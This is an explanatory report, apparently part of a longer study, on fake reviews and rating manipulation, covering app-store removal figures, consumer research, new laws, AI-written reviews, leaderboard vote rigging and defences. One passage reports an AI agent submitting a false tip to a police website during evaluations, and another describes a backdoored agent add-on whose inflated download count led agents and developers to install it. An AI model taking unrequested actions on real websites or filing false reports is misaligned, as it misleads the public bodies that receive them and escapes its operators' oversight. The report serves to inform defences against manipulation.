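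Apple blocked close to 195 million of the over 1.3 billion ratings and reviews it processed in 2025 as fraudulent, or about 15%, according to its report *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). For 2024, Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025) reports that it removed over 143 million of more than 1.2 billion, or about 12%. The increase could reflect more fakes, a better filter or a change in how Apple counted. Apple describes the 2024 reviews as "removed" and the 2025 ones as blocked before they appeared.

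Apple's totals for 2021 and 2025 may not be comparable. In 2021 it blocked over 94 million reviews and 170 million ratings, far more than in 2025, but it said they had failed its moderation standards, which may cover more than fraud. The totals also leave out fakes that Apple prevented by refusing to open accounts. It rejected 1.1 billion customer accounts as fraudulent in 2025, up from 711 million in 2024.

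Neither announcement gives the filter's recall or error rate. If Apple wrongly blocked 1% of genuine ratings and reviews in 2025, it blocked about 11 million. Such errors matter more for safety than for shopping. A filter that looks for sudden bursts of one-star reviews could easily remove real warnings, because a dangerous update can also produce a burst.

In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, outside researchers Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied every app that reached the top 1,500 in Apple's App Store in China between November 2018 and October 2019. These 40,570 apps had 58 million reviews, and Apple filtered out roughly 10% of them. Using the number of reviews, their star ratings and a language model, the researchers classed 86% of the filtered reviews as manipulated.

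In the formula above, p × r was therefore about 8.6%. The other 1.4% includes any genuine reviews Apple removed by mistake, and probably abusive or irrelevant ones it removed deliberately. If the researchers classified the reviews correctly, at least 8.6% of all reviews were fake. The true share could be much higher, because they looked for fakes only among the reviews Apple had removed.

### Suspicious reviews and the 30% figure

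In *Apple App store and Google Play flooded with fake reviews*, the British consumer organisation Which? counted apps with suspicious reviews rather than the reviews themselves. Its investigators posed as a developer in Facebook groups, where people offered them reviews for as little as £1.70 each. They listed apps that had paid for positive reviews and compared more than 18,000 of their reviews with those of well-known apps. The apps that had paid had more five-star reviews, sudden clusters of high ratings, very short positive reviews and more subjective language.

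Which? then looked for these patterns in 900,000 reviews of the top 100 apps in two categories. In health and fitness, the category that includes Replika, 17% of the apps in Apple's store and 25% of those on Google Play had suspicious reviews. For games, the figures were 15% and 22%.

These percentages can't be converted into a share of reviews, because an app in this group might have dozens of suspicious reviews or thousands. Which? compared a dating app that had bought reviews, where 60.5% of reviews gave five stars, with Tinder, where 9.7% did. But many honest apps would also show some of the same patterns. Genuine ratings are often five stars and genuine reviews are often very short, so a popular, honest chatbot could look suspicious in at least two ways. The analysis is also several years old, and Which? published it before Parliament passed Britain's current law on fake reviews.

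The British Department for Business and Trade's *Investigating the prevalence and impact of fake reviews* (2023) estimates that 11% to 15% of reviews for consumer electronics, home and kitchen goods, and sports and outdoor products on British shopping sites are "likely fake". The researchers estimated how common fake text was, but did not cover services or the effect of inflated star ratings. They could seldom know for certain who had written a review and why, so their range is an estimate based on suspicion.

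The range resembles Apple's 12% and 15% but does not confirm them. Apple counted reviews that it had stopped, while the government's researchers were presumably looking at reviews that shoppers could still see. If one store blocked 15% of its reviews without error and 13% of the rest were fake, the original prevalence would be

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.13 ≈ 26%

and the filter's recall would be about 58%.

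Other estimates are higher but have less support. Alchemer's *Fake Reviews in Google Play and Apple App Store*, a software company's blog post, repeats an estimate that up to a third of online reviews are fake, without naming its source. The estimate may go back to 2012, when The New York Times printed a figure of about one-third from Bing Liu, a data-mining expert at the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Fake and misleading reviews*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), quotes "up to 50%" and credits it to Truth Engine, but doesn't give a method either.

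A figure that begins with "up to" may describe only the worst product category on the worst site. In Apple's store, a 15% removal rate would mean a prevalence of 30% if the filter caught half the fakes, but it fits a prevalence of 15% equally well. A rate of 30% is therefore possible but not established, particularly for AI apps, which none of these estimates covers separately.

### What fakes do to an app's ranking

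Fake reviews can bring an app new users before the store removes the reviews. Gu and colleagues measured how apps' chart positions changed after the apps received reviews that Apple later filtered out. For an app starting at about position 740, doubling the number of five-star fakes was associated with an 11.1% improvement within a week, or 82 places. An app near the top would gain far fewer places.

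Fake one-star reviews also seemed to help an app's ranking, although a rival who posts them presumably wants to hurt it. Doubling them was associated with an improvement of 9.2%, or 68 places. The researchers suggest that readers recognise many of these attacks, because negative fakes differed more in language from genuine reviews than positive fakes did. Readers may then ignore the complaint while the extra reviews make the app more visible.

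Other explanations are possible. The services that sell five-star reviews may also sell fake downloads, which would raise an app's position even if no reader believed the reviews. Rivals may also be more likely to attack an app that is already climbing, so the pattern for one-star fakes is weaker evidence that sabotage backfires than the number of places suggests.

The association turned negative after about a month, as Apple found and removed the fakes. According to the abstract of *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, this correction could take up to six months to have its full effect. A new companion app could gain many users in that time.

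The University of Hong Kong's summary of the research contradicts itself on whether fake reviews work better for small developers, which matters to a buyer considering an app from an unknown company. According to its list of highlights, fake reviews work less well for unknown developers, while the main text twice states that they work less well for large, established ones. The main text is more detailed, but the highlight better fits the researchers' theory that people examine risky choices more carefully. The abstract doesn't mention developer size, so neither version is safe to rely on.

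### Misinformation and mistrust on Amazon

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) separates two ways fake reviews harm shoppers on Amazon. False ratings lead people to buy worse products (misinformation), and people come to doubt all ratings, including those of honest sellers (mistrust).

In their model, a shopper who sees a rating estimates quality as

expected quality = P × Q + (1 − P) × R

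where R is the quality that the rating suggests, P is the probability, in the shopper's mind, that the seller bought fakes, and Q is the quality the shopper would expect if so. Suppose the rating suggests that 90% of buyers were happy. A shopper who sees a 40% chance of fakes, and would expect 60% of buyers to be happy in that case, arrives at 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 78%. The shopper marks down an honest product with the same rating by just as much.

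Research assistants found products with fake reviews by watching private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. A recruit buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review as a "verified purchase". The seller then refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes adding $5 to $10. The assistants recorded about 1,500 such products between October 2019 and June 2020.

The researchers then showed product pages to 401 people and asked how likely it was that each seller had bought fake reviews. The average answer was 42% for sellers who had and 39% for sellers who hadn't. In a second survey, people who chose to read the reviews did no better, with averages of 35.2% and 34.8%.

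The payment scheme in the first survey could reward people for misreporting their beliefs. People who answered x% earned x cents if the seller had bought fake reviews and 100 − x cents otherwise. Someone who believed there was a 40% chance that the seller had bought them would earn 52 cents on average by answering honestly and 60 cents by answering zero. This makes the exact level of suspicion uncertain, but it can't easily explain why people were almost equally suspicious of both groups.

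Gandhi and colleagues used the survey and Amazon's sales data to simulate the market with and without fake reviews. The table shows changes relative to a market with no fake reviews where shoppers trust reviews, after sellers have adjusted their prices. Consumer welfare is the value shoppers get from their purchases minus what they pay.

| | Fakes, but shoppers trust reviews | No fakes, but shoppers mistrust reviews | Fakes and mistrust |
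|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer welfare | −0.8% | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| Profits of sellers who buy fakes | +30% | −4% | +28% |
| Profits of honest sellers | −3% | −2% | −5% |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

The average loss to a consumer is about 15 cents. The paper's introduction gives 24 cents, but the simulation results support the lower figure. Mistrust of ratings does consumers little harm because sellers whose ratings no longer set them apart have to compete on price. Sellers who bought fake reviews sold 25.4% more units, and honest sellers sold 4.1% fewer. The later version of the study has slightly larger changes, of 27.2% and 4.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

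An experiment found a much larger loss. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson and colleagues had 10,000 people in Britain choose among five equally priced products, one of them inferior, on a site resembling Amazon. Gandhi and colleagues report the loss in that experiment as 12 cents per dollar spent. The two results don't measure the same thing, because the experiment kept prices fixed and its estimate concerns the direct effect of misleading reviews.

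The last row of the table matters for any store that polices its own reviews. The 2024 draft says Amazon gains slightly from fakes overall, but its simulation shows a loss, and the later version (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) concludes that fakes ultimately harm the platform. Yet if Amazon removed every fake and shoppers stayed as suspicious as before, its revenue would fall further, from 1.0% below the ideal to 1.7% below. Amazon does better if people believe it is removing fakes, which is a reason to want independent checks on any store's removal figures, including Apple's.

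The study's data also show that a prevalence figure depends on what one counts. Sellers had bought fake reviews for three in ten of the roughly 4,500 products in the main comparison, largely because the researchers built the sample around such products. About half of the five-star reviews on those products came from suspected fake reviewers. But those products averaged only 193 reviews each, while their close competitors averaged 1,266. If half of all the reviews on the products with bought reviews were fake, and none on the competitors were, only about 3% of all reviews in the comparison would be fake.

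None of this measures injury. A lower price partly compensates a shopper who pays $24 for a disappointing blender and loses a few dollars of value, but a cheaper subscription doesn't compensate a parent who ignored a true warning about a companion app.

### What fakes do to a safety signal

Fake praise can cancel the effect of a serious problem on a product's star average. In Gandhi and colleagues' data, fake reviews raised the ratings of products whose sellers bought them by an average of 0.7 stars. Complaints about sexual situations would have lowered the average of the video-chat app ChatLive by about the same amount.

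Bought reviews hide warnings from people more than from software. Suppose an app has 10,000 genuine reviews, ten of which describe serious harm, and the developer buys 10,000 five-star reviews. A parent who reads a random handful is then about half as likely to see a warning. In practice the odds may be worse, because Which? found that manipulated "helpful" votes can push negative reviews down the page. A program that reads every review will still find as many of the ten reports as before, perhaps with a few more false alarms. An analyst should therefore track harm reports per million users rather than their share of reviews, which a developer can halve by buying praise.

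Fake warnings are harder for software to handle. Which? was quoted £1.70 for a five-star review. If a one-star review costs the same, a rival could buy ten fake warnings for £17, enough to match those ten real reports. The developer of a dangerous app can also claim that competitors wrote the true reviews.

An investigator can often determine whether a review is true by testing the product or reading the conversation log. Asking users to include the conversation in a structured report also makes lying harder. Most people reading an app's reviews can't make these checks, so they have to decide how much to believe.

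Readers who know that fakes are common can reasonably discount a true report. Suppose 1% of companion apps are dangerous and 60% of the dangerous ones receive at least one true report of harm. If 2% of all apps also receive a fake report, an app with a report has about a 23% chance of being dangerous. If 20% of apps receive a fake report, the chance falls to about 3%. That is still three times the original 1%, but few parents would delete an app over it, and a regulator with many apps to examine might not open an inquiry.

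Advice about fake reviews can also lead people to miss warnings. The CMA tells shoppers that three- and four-star reviews are unlikely to be fake and can be particularly useful. This is sensible for choosing a hotel, but a parent whose child was harmed by an app will probably give it one star, so anyone who reads only the three- and four-star reviews is likely to miss the warning.

### The law on fake reviews

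The US FTC's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect on 21 October 2024, bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also covers undisclosed reviews by a company's own staff, review sites that only appear independent, the suppression of negative reviews, and fake followers or likes. The FTC can take offenders straight to federal court and seek more than $53,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026).

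The ban on suppression could help a safety analyst most, because it stops a company from publishing only the praise and implying that it has published everything. But companies may still leave out reviews that contain personal information or that are defamatory, harassing or clearly false. A mother's account of her son's breakdown is full of personal information, so a company might lawfully omit it. The rule also doesn't seem to stop developers from asking for ratings when users are most likely to be satisfied, as Apple recommends.

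Enforcement began slowly. The FTC first sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helps children grow taller. It accused them of rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had invented local repair businesses and praised them in fake reviews.

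A larger case followed in November, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle federal claims that it had deceived American customers (CBS News, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims*). The FTC alleged that Shein had suppressed negative reviews and misrepresented shipping times (Hooke, 2026, *Shopped at Shein?*). The settlement covers both allegations, so it doesn't show how much Shein would have paid for suppressing reviews alone.

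Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews, paid reviews that aren't clearly labelled, the hiding of negative reviews and misleading star ratings. The CMA can rule that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover without going to court. Platforms must take "reasonable and proportionate steps" against fakes, and the CMA expects more from larger or riskier ones, according to Cripps' *Fake reviews you could be fined even if innocent*. This duty could apply to an app store that ignores obvious manipulation.

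The CMA first checked more than 100 companies that publish reviews and sent advisory letters to 54, 90% of which made changes. In March 2026 it opened investigations into five companies, the first formal review cases under the Act, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. It is investigating whether Autotrader and Feefo left one-star reviews of car dealers unpublished, whether Dignity's staff reviewed its crematoria, whether Just Eat's restaurant ratings were inflated, and whether Pasta Evangelists gave discounts for five-star reviews.

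The CMA had expected to give an update on these cases in September, but on 14 October Cochrane (2026) wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five investigations were continuing and that an update would come "in the coming months". Meanwhile, sellers are still recruiting fake reviewers through Facebook and using sophisticated methods to avoid detection, according to *Five Stars Only*, Osborne's (2026) report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project.

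None of these American or British review cases is about an AI product. The CMA is investigating how Microsoft told customers about subscription changes that added its AI assistant, Copilot, but the case is not about whether Copilot is safe.

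## AI-written reviews and automated manipulation of ratings

Sellers who recruit fake reviewers through Facebook have to pay a person for each review. A language model can now write the text and make each review sound like it came from a different customer. A developer could use one to hide warnings among believable praise, and a rival could use one to invent reports of injuries. Researchers have measured some of the effects, but there is little data on other feared abuses, such as AI agents running thousands of review accounts.

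### What language models make cheaper

The text of a review now costs almost nothing to generate. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) reports that in July 2024 OpenAI charged $0.00015 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.0006 per 1,000 output tokens for its new GPT-4o mini model. The average review on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, is 33 words long. If each review took 200 tokens of instructions, generating 10,000 of that length would cost about 60 cents. Review sellers quoted the consumer group Which? at least £1.70 for a single review.

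That £1.70 also paid for an account that the store would accept, which a model can't supply by writing. AI agents, which can browse websites and fill in forms, could do much of the work of running accounts. A very small staff could then carry out astroturfing, which is coordinated feedback made to look like the independent opinions of many people. But nobody seems to have measured how many review accounts agents already run. An agent still needs an email address, phone number or payment card wherever a store asks for one, so accounts are probably now the main expense.

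Repetition used to expose low-effort fake reviews. If someone posts the same paragraph from fifty accounts with a few words changed, software can find the pattern by comparing the texts. But a language model can write fifty reviews that share no sentences and mention different features and annoyances. Filters that match wording will catch fewer of these, but filters that look at who posted a review, and when, can still work.

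### Whether readers and software can tell

People seem unable to tell AI-written reviews from real ones, at least for household goods. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 50 Amazon reviews, half written by customers and half by OpenAI's o1 model. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although their average confidence was about 67%.

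They accepted 65.8% of the real reviews as real, but also 64.2% of the fakes. If half of all reviews are real, one that a reader judges to be real therefore has a chance of

0.658 / (0.658 + 0.642) ≈ 50.6%

of being so. The reader's judgment adds almost nothing.

Participants were more suspicious of praise than of criticism. Among reviews with high ratings, they spotted more of the fakes but also rejected more of the real ones, and they tended to believe negative reviews whether or not a customer had written them. This helps both a parent who posts a true warning and a rival who invents one. Readers may have recognized many of the fake one-star reviews that Gu and colleagues studied because the language was unusual, but a language model could make it much less so.

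Meng and colleagues also gave the 50 reviews to seven AI models, whose accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. Most of the models labelled nearly every review real, and on average they caught 9% of the fakes. Even o1 detected almost none of the fakes it had written. The test had only 25 fakes, and the researchers had not trained the models for the task. Newer models may be more accurate, but the fakes they write are probably also harder to detect.

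A specially trained detector can do far better on text similar to its training data. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, generated 78,000 reviews with six models and trained a program to recognise them. On reviews from the same collection that were not used in training, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.98%. It did worse on a public test set of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. A score near 100% is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a real store, where sellers can choose a model or style that was not in its training data.

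Detail is not a reliable sign that a review is honest, and it wasn't before chatbots. Simon Fraser University's *Fake doctor reviews trusted more than real ones, SFU study finds* (2026) describes a study of 35,000 reviews of Indian clinicians from 2015 to 2017. The researchers verified 8,313 fakes posted by clinicians and their staff. In a random sample of 5,000 reviews, the fakes were longer, gave more detail about symptoms and treatment, and received more "helpful" votes. Real patients tend to keep such details private.

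Aishwarya Deep Shukla, the study's lead author, advises patients to be cautious about reviews with unusually detailed medical information. This advice may help someone choosing a dentist, but it would also lead readers to distrust a mother who described her son's delusions and medication, which are details an investigator needs.

### How much AI-written text appears on real platforms

The clearest published figure for AI-written reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells detection software. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products through Pangram's detector, which flagged 909 (3%) as AI-generated. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others.

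Spero gives no error rate, and with a share this small the error rate matters a great deal. If the detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the true share p satisfies

0.03 = 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p)

so p is about 2.2%. If it wrongly flags 3% of human reviews, the result is consistent with no AI-written reviews at all. The company could have estimated the error rate by running the detector on reviews from before ChatGPT.

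*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of AI-assisted text in 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency. Its method produces an estimate for a whole collection without labelling individual complaints. For complaints written before ChatGPT, the estimate was 1.5%, which must have been almost entirely false positives. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later, so most of the 17.7% is probably real.

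Many of these people presumably had a real dispute with a bank and wanted help explaining it. AI assistance was slightly more common in areas with less formal education, at 19.9% against 17.4% elsewhere. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may help people who are otherwise at a disadvantage when they complain, though their estimates don't show whether the complaints were true. A model can add details the writer never experienced, so an investigator should read the polished complaint and also ask the person what happened.

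An AI-written review may likewise be genuine, as when a real customer asks ChatGPT to tidy up an honest opinion. The FTC's rule is aimed at fake reviews, although Spero describes AI-generated reviews in general as illegal in the United States. Of the reviews Pangram flagged, 93% carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. Many of these may come from ordinary buyers, and others from recruits whose purchases the seller refunded.

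### Signs of AI-written attacks on Trustpilot

Lerman and colleagues looked for AI's effects without trying to identify AI-written text. They used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released models. Some Trustpilot reviews are verified, meaning that the site has linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience, and the researchers assumed that these were much less likely to be AI-written. They compared the week before each date with the week after:

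effect = (change in unverified ratings) − (change in verified ratings)

Unverified ratings fell by about 0.0126 stars while verified ratings rose by 0.0045, a relative drop of 0.017 stars. Compared with verified reviews, the share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the five-star share fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for most of the effect, and price cuts had little influence. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that businesses used the new models to attack competitors.

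The change is about as small as the effect that Replika's harassment complaints would have had on its star average. It also has other possible causes. Angry customers may have used a new model to write complaints they would otherwise have abandoned, and Trustpilot's filter may catch fake praise more easily than fake criticism. With only ten release dates, a coincidence in one or two weeks could also matter. For example, one release came on 18 December 2024, so the following week included many late Christmas deliveries.

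The researchers found no significant change in the total number of reviews or in how similar their texts were, though they found some evidence of short bursts of reviews. They can't say what share of Trustpilot's reviews AI wrote. The site removes roughly 6% of reviews as fake, and the researchers saw only those that remained.

### Praise for malicious apps

DoubleVerify, an advertising-measurement company, has studied AI-written reviews that may trick people into downloading apps infected with malware (Fortune, 2024). It counted more than three times as many apps with AI-written fake reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023. MediaPost's *AI-Generated Fake Reviews Found Across App Stores* reports that DoubleVerify judged half of one streaming app's reviews to be fake.

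DoubleVerify's *The Hidden Threat of AI-Powered Fake App Reviews* (2025) says that the company's investigations into mobile app fraud doubled in 2023. The increase may partly reflect a more thorough search. DoubleVerify sells protection against this kind of fraud, and its published claims omit details needed to check them, such as the number of apps and the error rate. The reports give a store enough reason to inspect the apps, but they don't establish how common AI-powered fake reviews are.

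### Votes on model leaderboards

AI models also have their own kind of public rating. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. By May 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena. It turns the votes into scores chosen so that, for models with scores A and B,

probability that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

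A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, so a model can rank above several rivals even if it is only slightly more popular.

A developer can raise its leaderboard score without any false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million votes and found that a few large companies had tested many versions privately and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The advantage will last as long as the published score relies on the same votes.

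Singh and colleagues also found that companies can train models to suit the site's voters. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The site's operator, Arena, disputes their account, saying that any developer may submit as many versions as it has capacity to test and that larger companies naturally submit more.

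Deliberately false votes can also change how models rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that only hundreds of false votes could raise a model's rank in a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model ranked first. Random changes had very little effect on the ranking.

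Three votes can decide first place only if the leading models are almost tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new leader to be ahead by more than the margin of error, changing the leader took an average of 13 times as many altered votes across the data they tested. Buyers can therefore avoid much of the problem by treating models with overlapping margins of error as equal. Even a ranking free of manipulation would measure only people's preferences between answers, not the safety of those answers.

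### Stars and download counts

Software developers often judge a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by its stars, which users award to show interest or approval. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) reports six million suspected fake stars, meaning stars that people bought, exchanged or gave for a reward. Some project owners use fake stars to look successful, some job-seekers use them to improve their CVs, and others use them to promote malware. The estimate depends on how well the researchers' software recognises fakes, and it covers all kinds of code, not just AI.

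Download counts caused similar trouble in early 2026 on ClawHub, a public registry where anyone can publish add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. An add-on might connect the agent to a calendar, for example. ClawSouls describes a test in which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an add-on with a hidden back door and inflated its download count to more than 4,000. It became the most downloaded add-on on the site, and developers in seven countries ran it.

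Criminals were using the registry at about the same time. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious code, found hundreds of harmful add-ons from one account. Together, the add-ons had almost 7,000 downloads, and some were among the most downloaded on the site. It is unclear how many of those downloads were real, so the total can't be treated as a count of victims.

*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, separately reports a flaw that let outsiders inflate download counts and push an add-on to first place. Silverfort also offers a plugin that scans add-ons during installation. VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* points out that AI agents, like people, use popularity to choose what to install. An agent that picks the most downloaded add-on could install malware without its owner seeing the count.

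Ordinary reviews may gain influence in the same way. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) cites Trustpilot research suggesting that reviews are becoming commercially important beyond review sites because more people use AI to decide what to buy. Trustpilot has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a fake review could affect people who read only a chatbot's recommendation.

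### False reports from AI agents

An AI agent can send a false report even when nobody intends to deceive. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident that October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

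One tip doesn't show how often this happens, and the spam label limited the damage here. But investigators often look for fake reviews by asking who would profit from them, and nobody stood to profit from this one. A developer has a better chance of catching such a report because it can search its agents' logs for submitted forms and quickly tell the recipient. Websites that collect reports of harm could also ask whether an AI agent is filling in the form, although a malicious operator would have no reason to answer truthfully.

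### What the defences cost

Requiring proof of purchase makes each fake review more expensive, but it can also exclude many real complaints. Before the events that Lerman and colleagues studied, unverified Trustpilot reviews already averaged about one star lower than verified reviews of the same company, and their one-star share was about 26 percentage points higher. If that gap held across all reviews, roughly four in five one-star reviews would be unverified. The researchers suggest that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous, and that businesses may invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews.

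Many AI products are free, so a store would have to ask reviewers for proof of use instead of proof of purchase. This would do little to stop an AI agent, which can open an account and hold a real conversation with the product. It would also exclude people who have never used the product.

Identity checks make it harder for one person to run hundreds of accounts, but they also require users to attach their legal names to reports about sexual messages or a psychotic episode. Suppose a site receives 10 true reports of serious harm and 40 fakes. If identity checks stop 90% of the fakes and deter half of the people with true reports, 5 true reports and 4 fakes remain. The share of reports that are true rises from 20% to 56%, but half of the true reports are lost. An investigator who could have checked all 50 reports in a week would be worse off with the identity checks.

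According to Simon Fraser University, Shukla proposes a compromise in which a healthcare organisation or public agency confirms that a reviewer was a patient without publishing their name. For a chatbot, an independent body could confirm that a conversation took place and pass the conversation on without the user's identity. The user would still have to trust that body to keep their name secret, and the conversation itself might identify them.

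Account-network analysis looks for accounts that act together, such as those that review the same unrelated products within minutes of each other, a pattern that better writing does not hide. An expert quoted in The Star's *The Internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* (2024) recommends that platforms focus on such behaviour without discouraging honest users from using AI tools. But members of a support group who all post warnings on the same evening may look like a coordinated attack. Most of the data needed to tell the difference is available only to the platform, so outsiders can't easily check its decisions.

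Rate limits, which cap how often one account or internet address can post or vote, barely affect honest users, though they could inconvenience a school or helpline that reports on behalf of many people. They work best against crude attacks that need tens of thousands of votes, and less well against the attacks that Min and colleagues simulated with only hundreds. Huang and colleagues (2025), who worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, report in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that the site has combined rate limits with bot protection and software that detects malicious users, and that its developers were adding a login. They conclude that together these defences make manipulation substantially more expensive.

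### Using AI to filter and read reviews

AI can also help platforms find fake reviews. Google used generative AI to remove 160 million of them from its app store, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Google Uses AI to Remove 160 Million Fake Reviews* (2026). Trustpilot says its automated systems find about 82% of the fakes it removes. Neither figure measures how many fakes got through or how many genuine reviews the software deleted.

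A filter that treats AI-written text as proof of fraud would be especially harmful if applied to complaints. If about 18% of 10,000 complaints contain AI-assisted text, the filter would delete around 1,800, many of them probably genuine. Amazon and Trustpilot avoid this by allowing AI help with reviews of real experiences, while Yelp requires people to write their own, according to The Star. Yelp's rule is simpler, but it could exclude people who struggle to write in English.

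Cheap models also make it easier to read every genuine review. Namvarpour and colleagues had to limit their search of Replika's reviews to save money. At GPT-4o mini's 2024 price, processing all 154,315 reviews would cost about $10, assuming about 400 tokens per review, including instructions. A regulator could repeat that search every week for hundreds of apps. Shukla also expects AI to help real people write more complete and useful reviews, so such a search could find more.

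A model can't tell from a convincing account of harm whether the harm happened, so someone has to check. As fakes become more convincing, platforms and regulators will probably have to spend more of their money on those checks and rely less on judging the writing. If a store already limits how often accounts can post, it may be safer to keep unverified reviews out of the star average but still send any that describe serious harm to an investigator. A rival's invented injuries would then waste some of the investigator's time without changing the rating, and a frightened user could still report a real injury anonymously.
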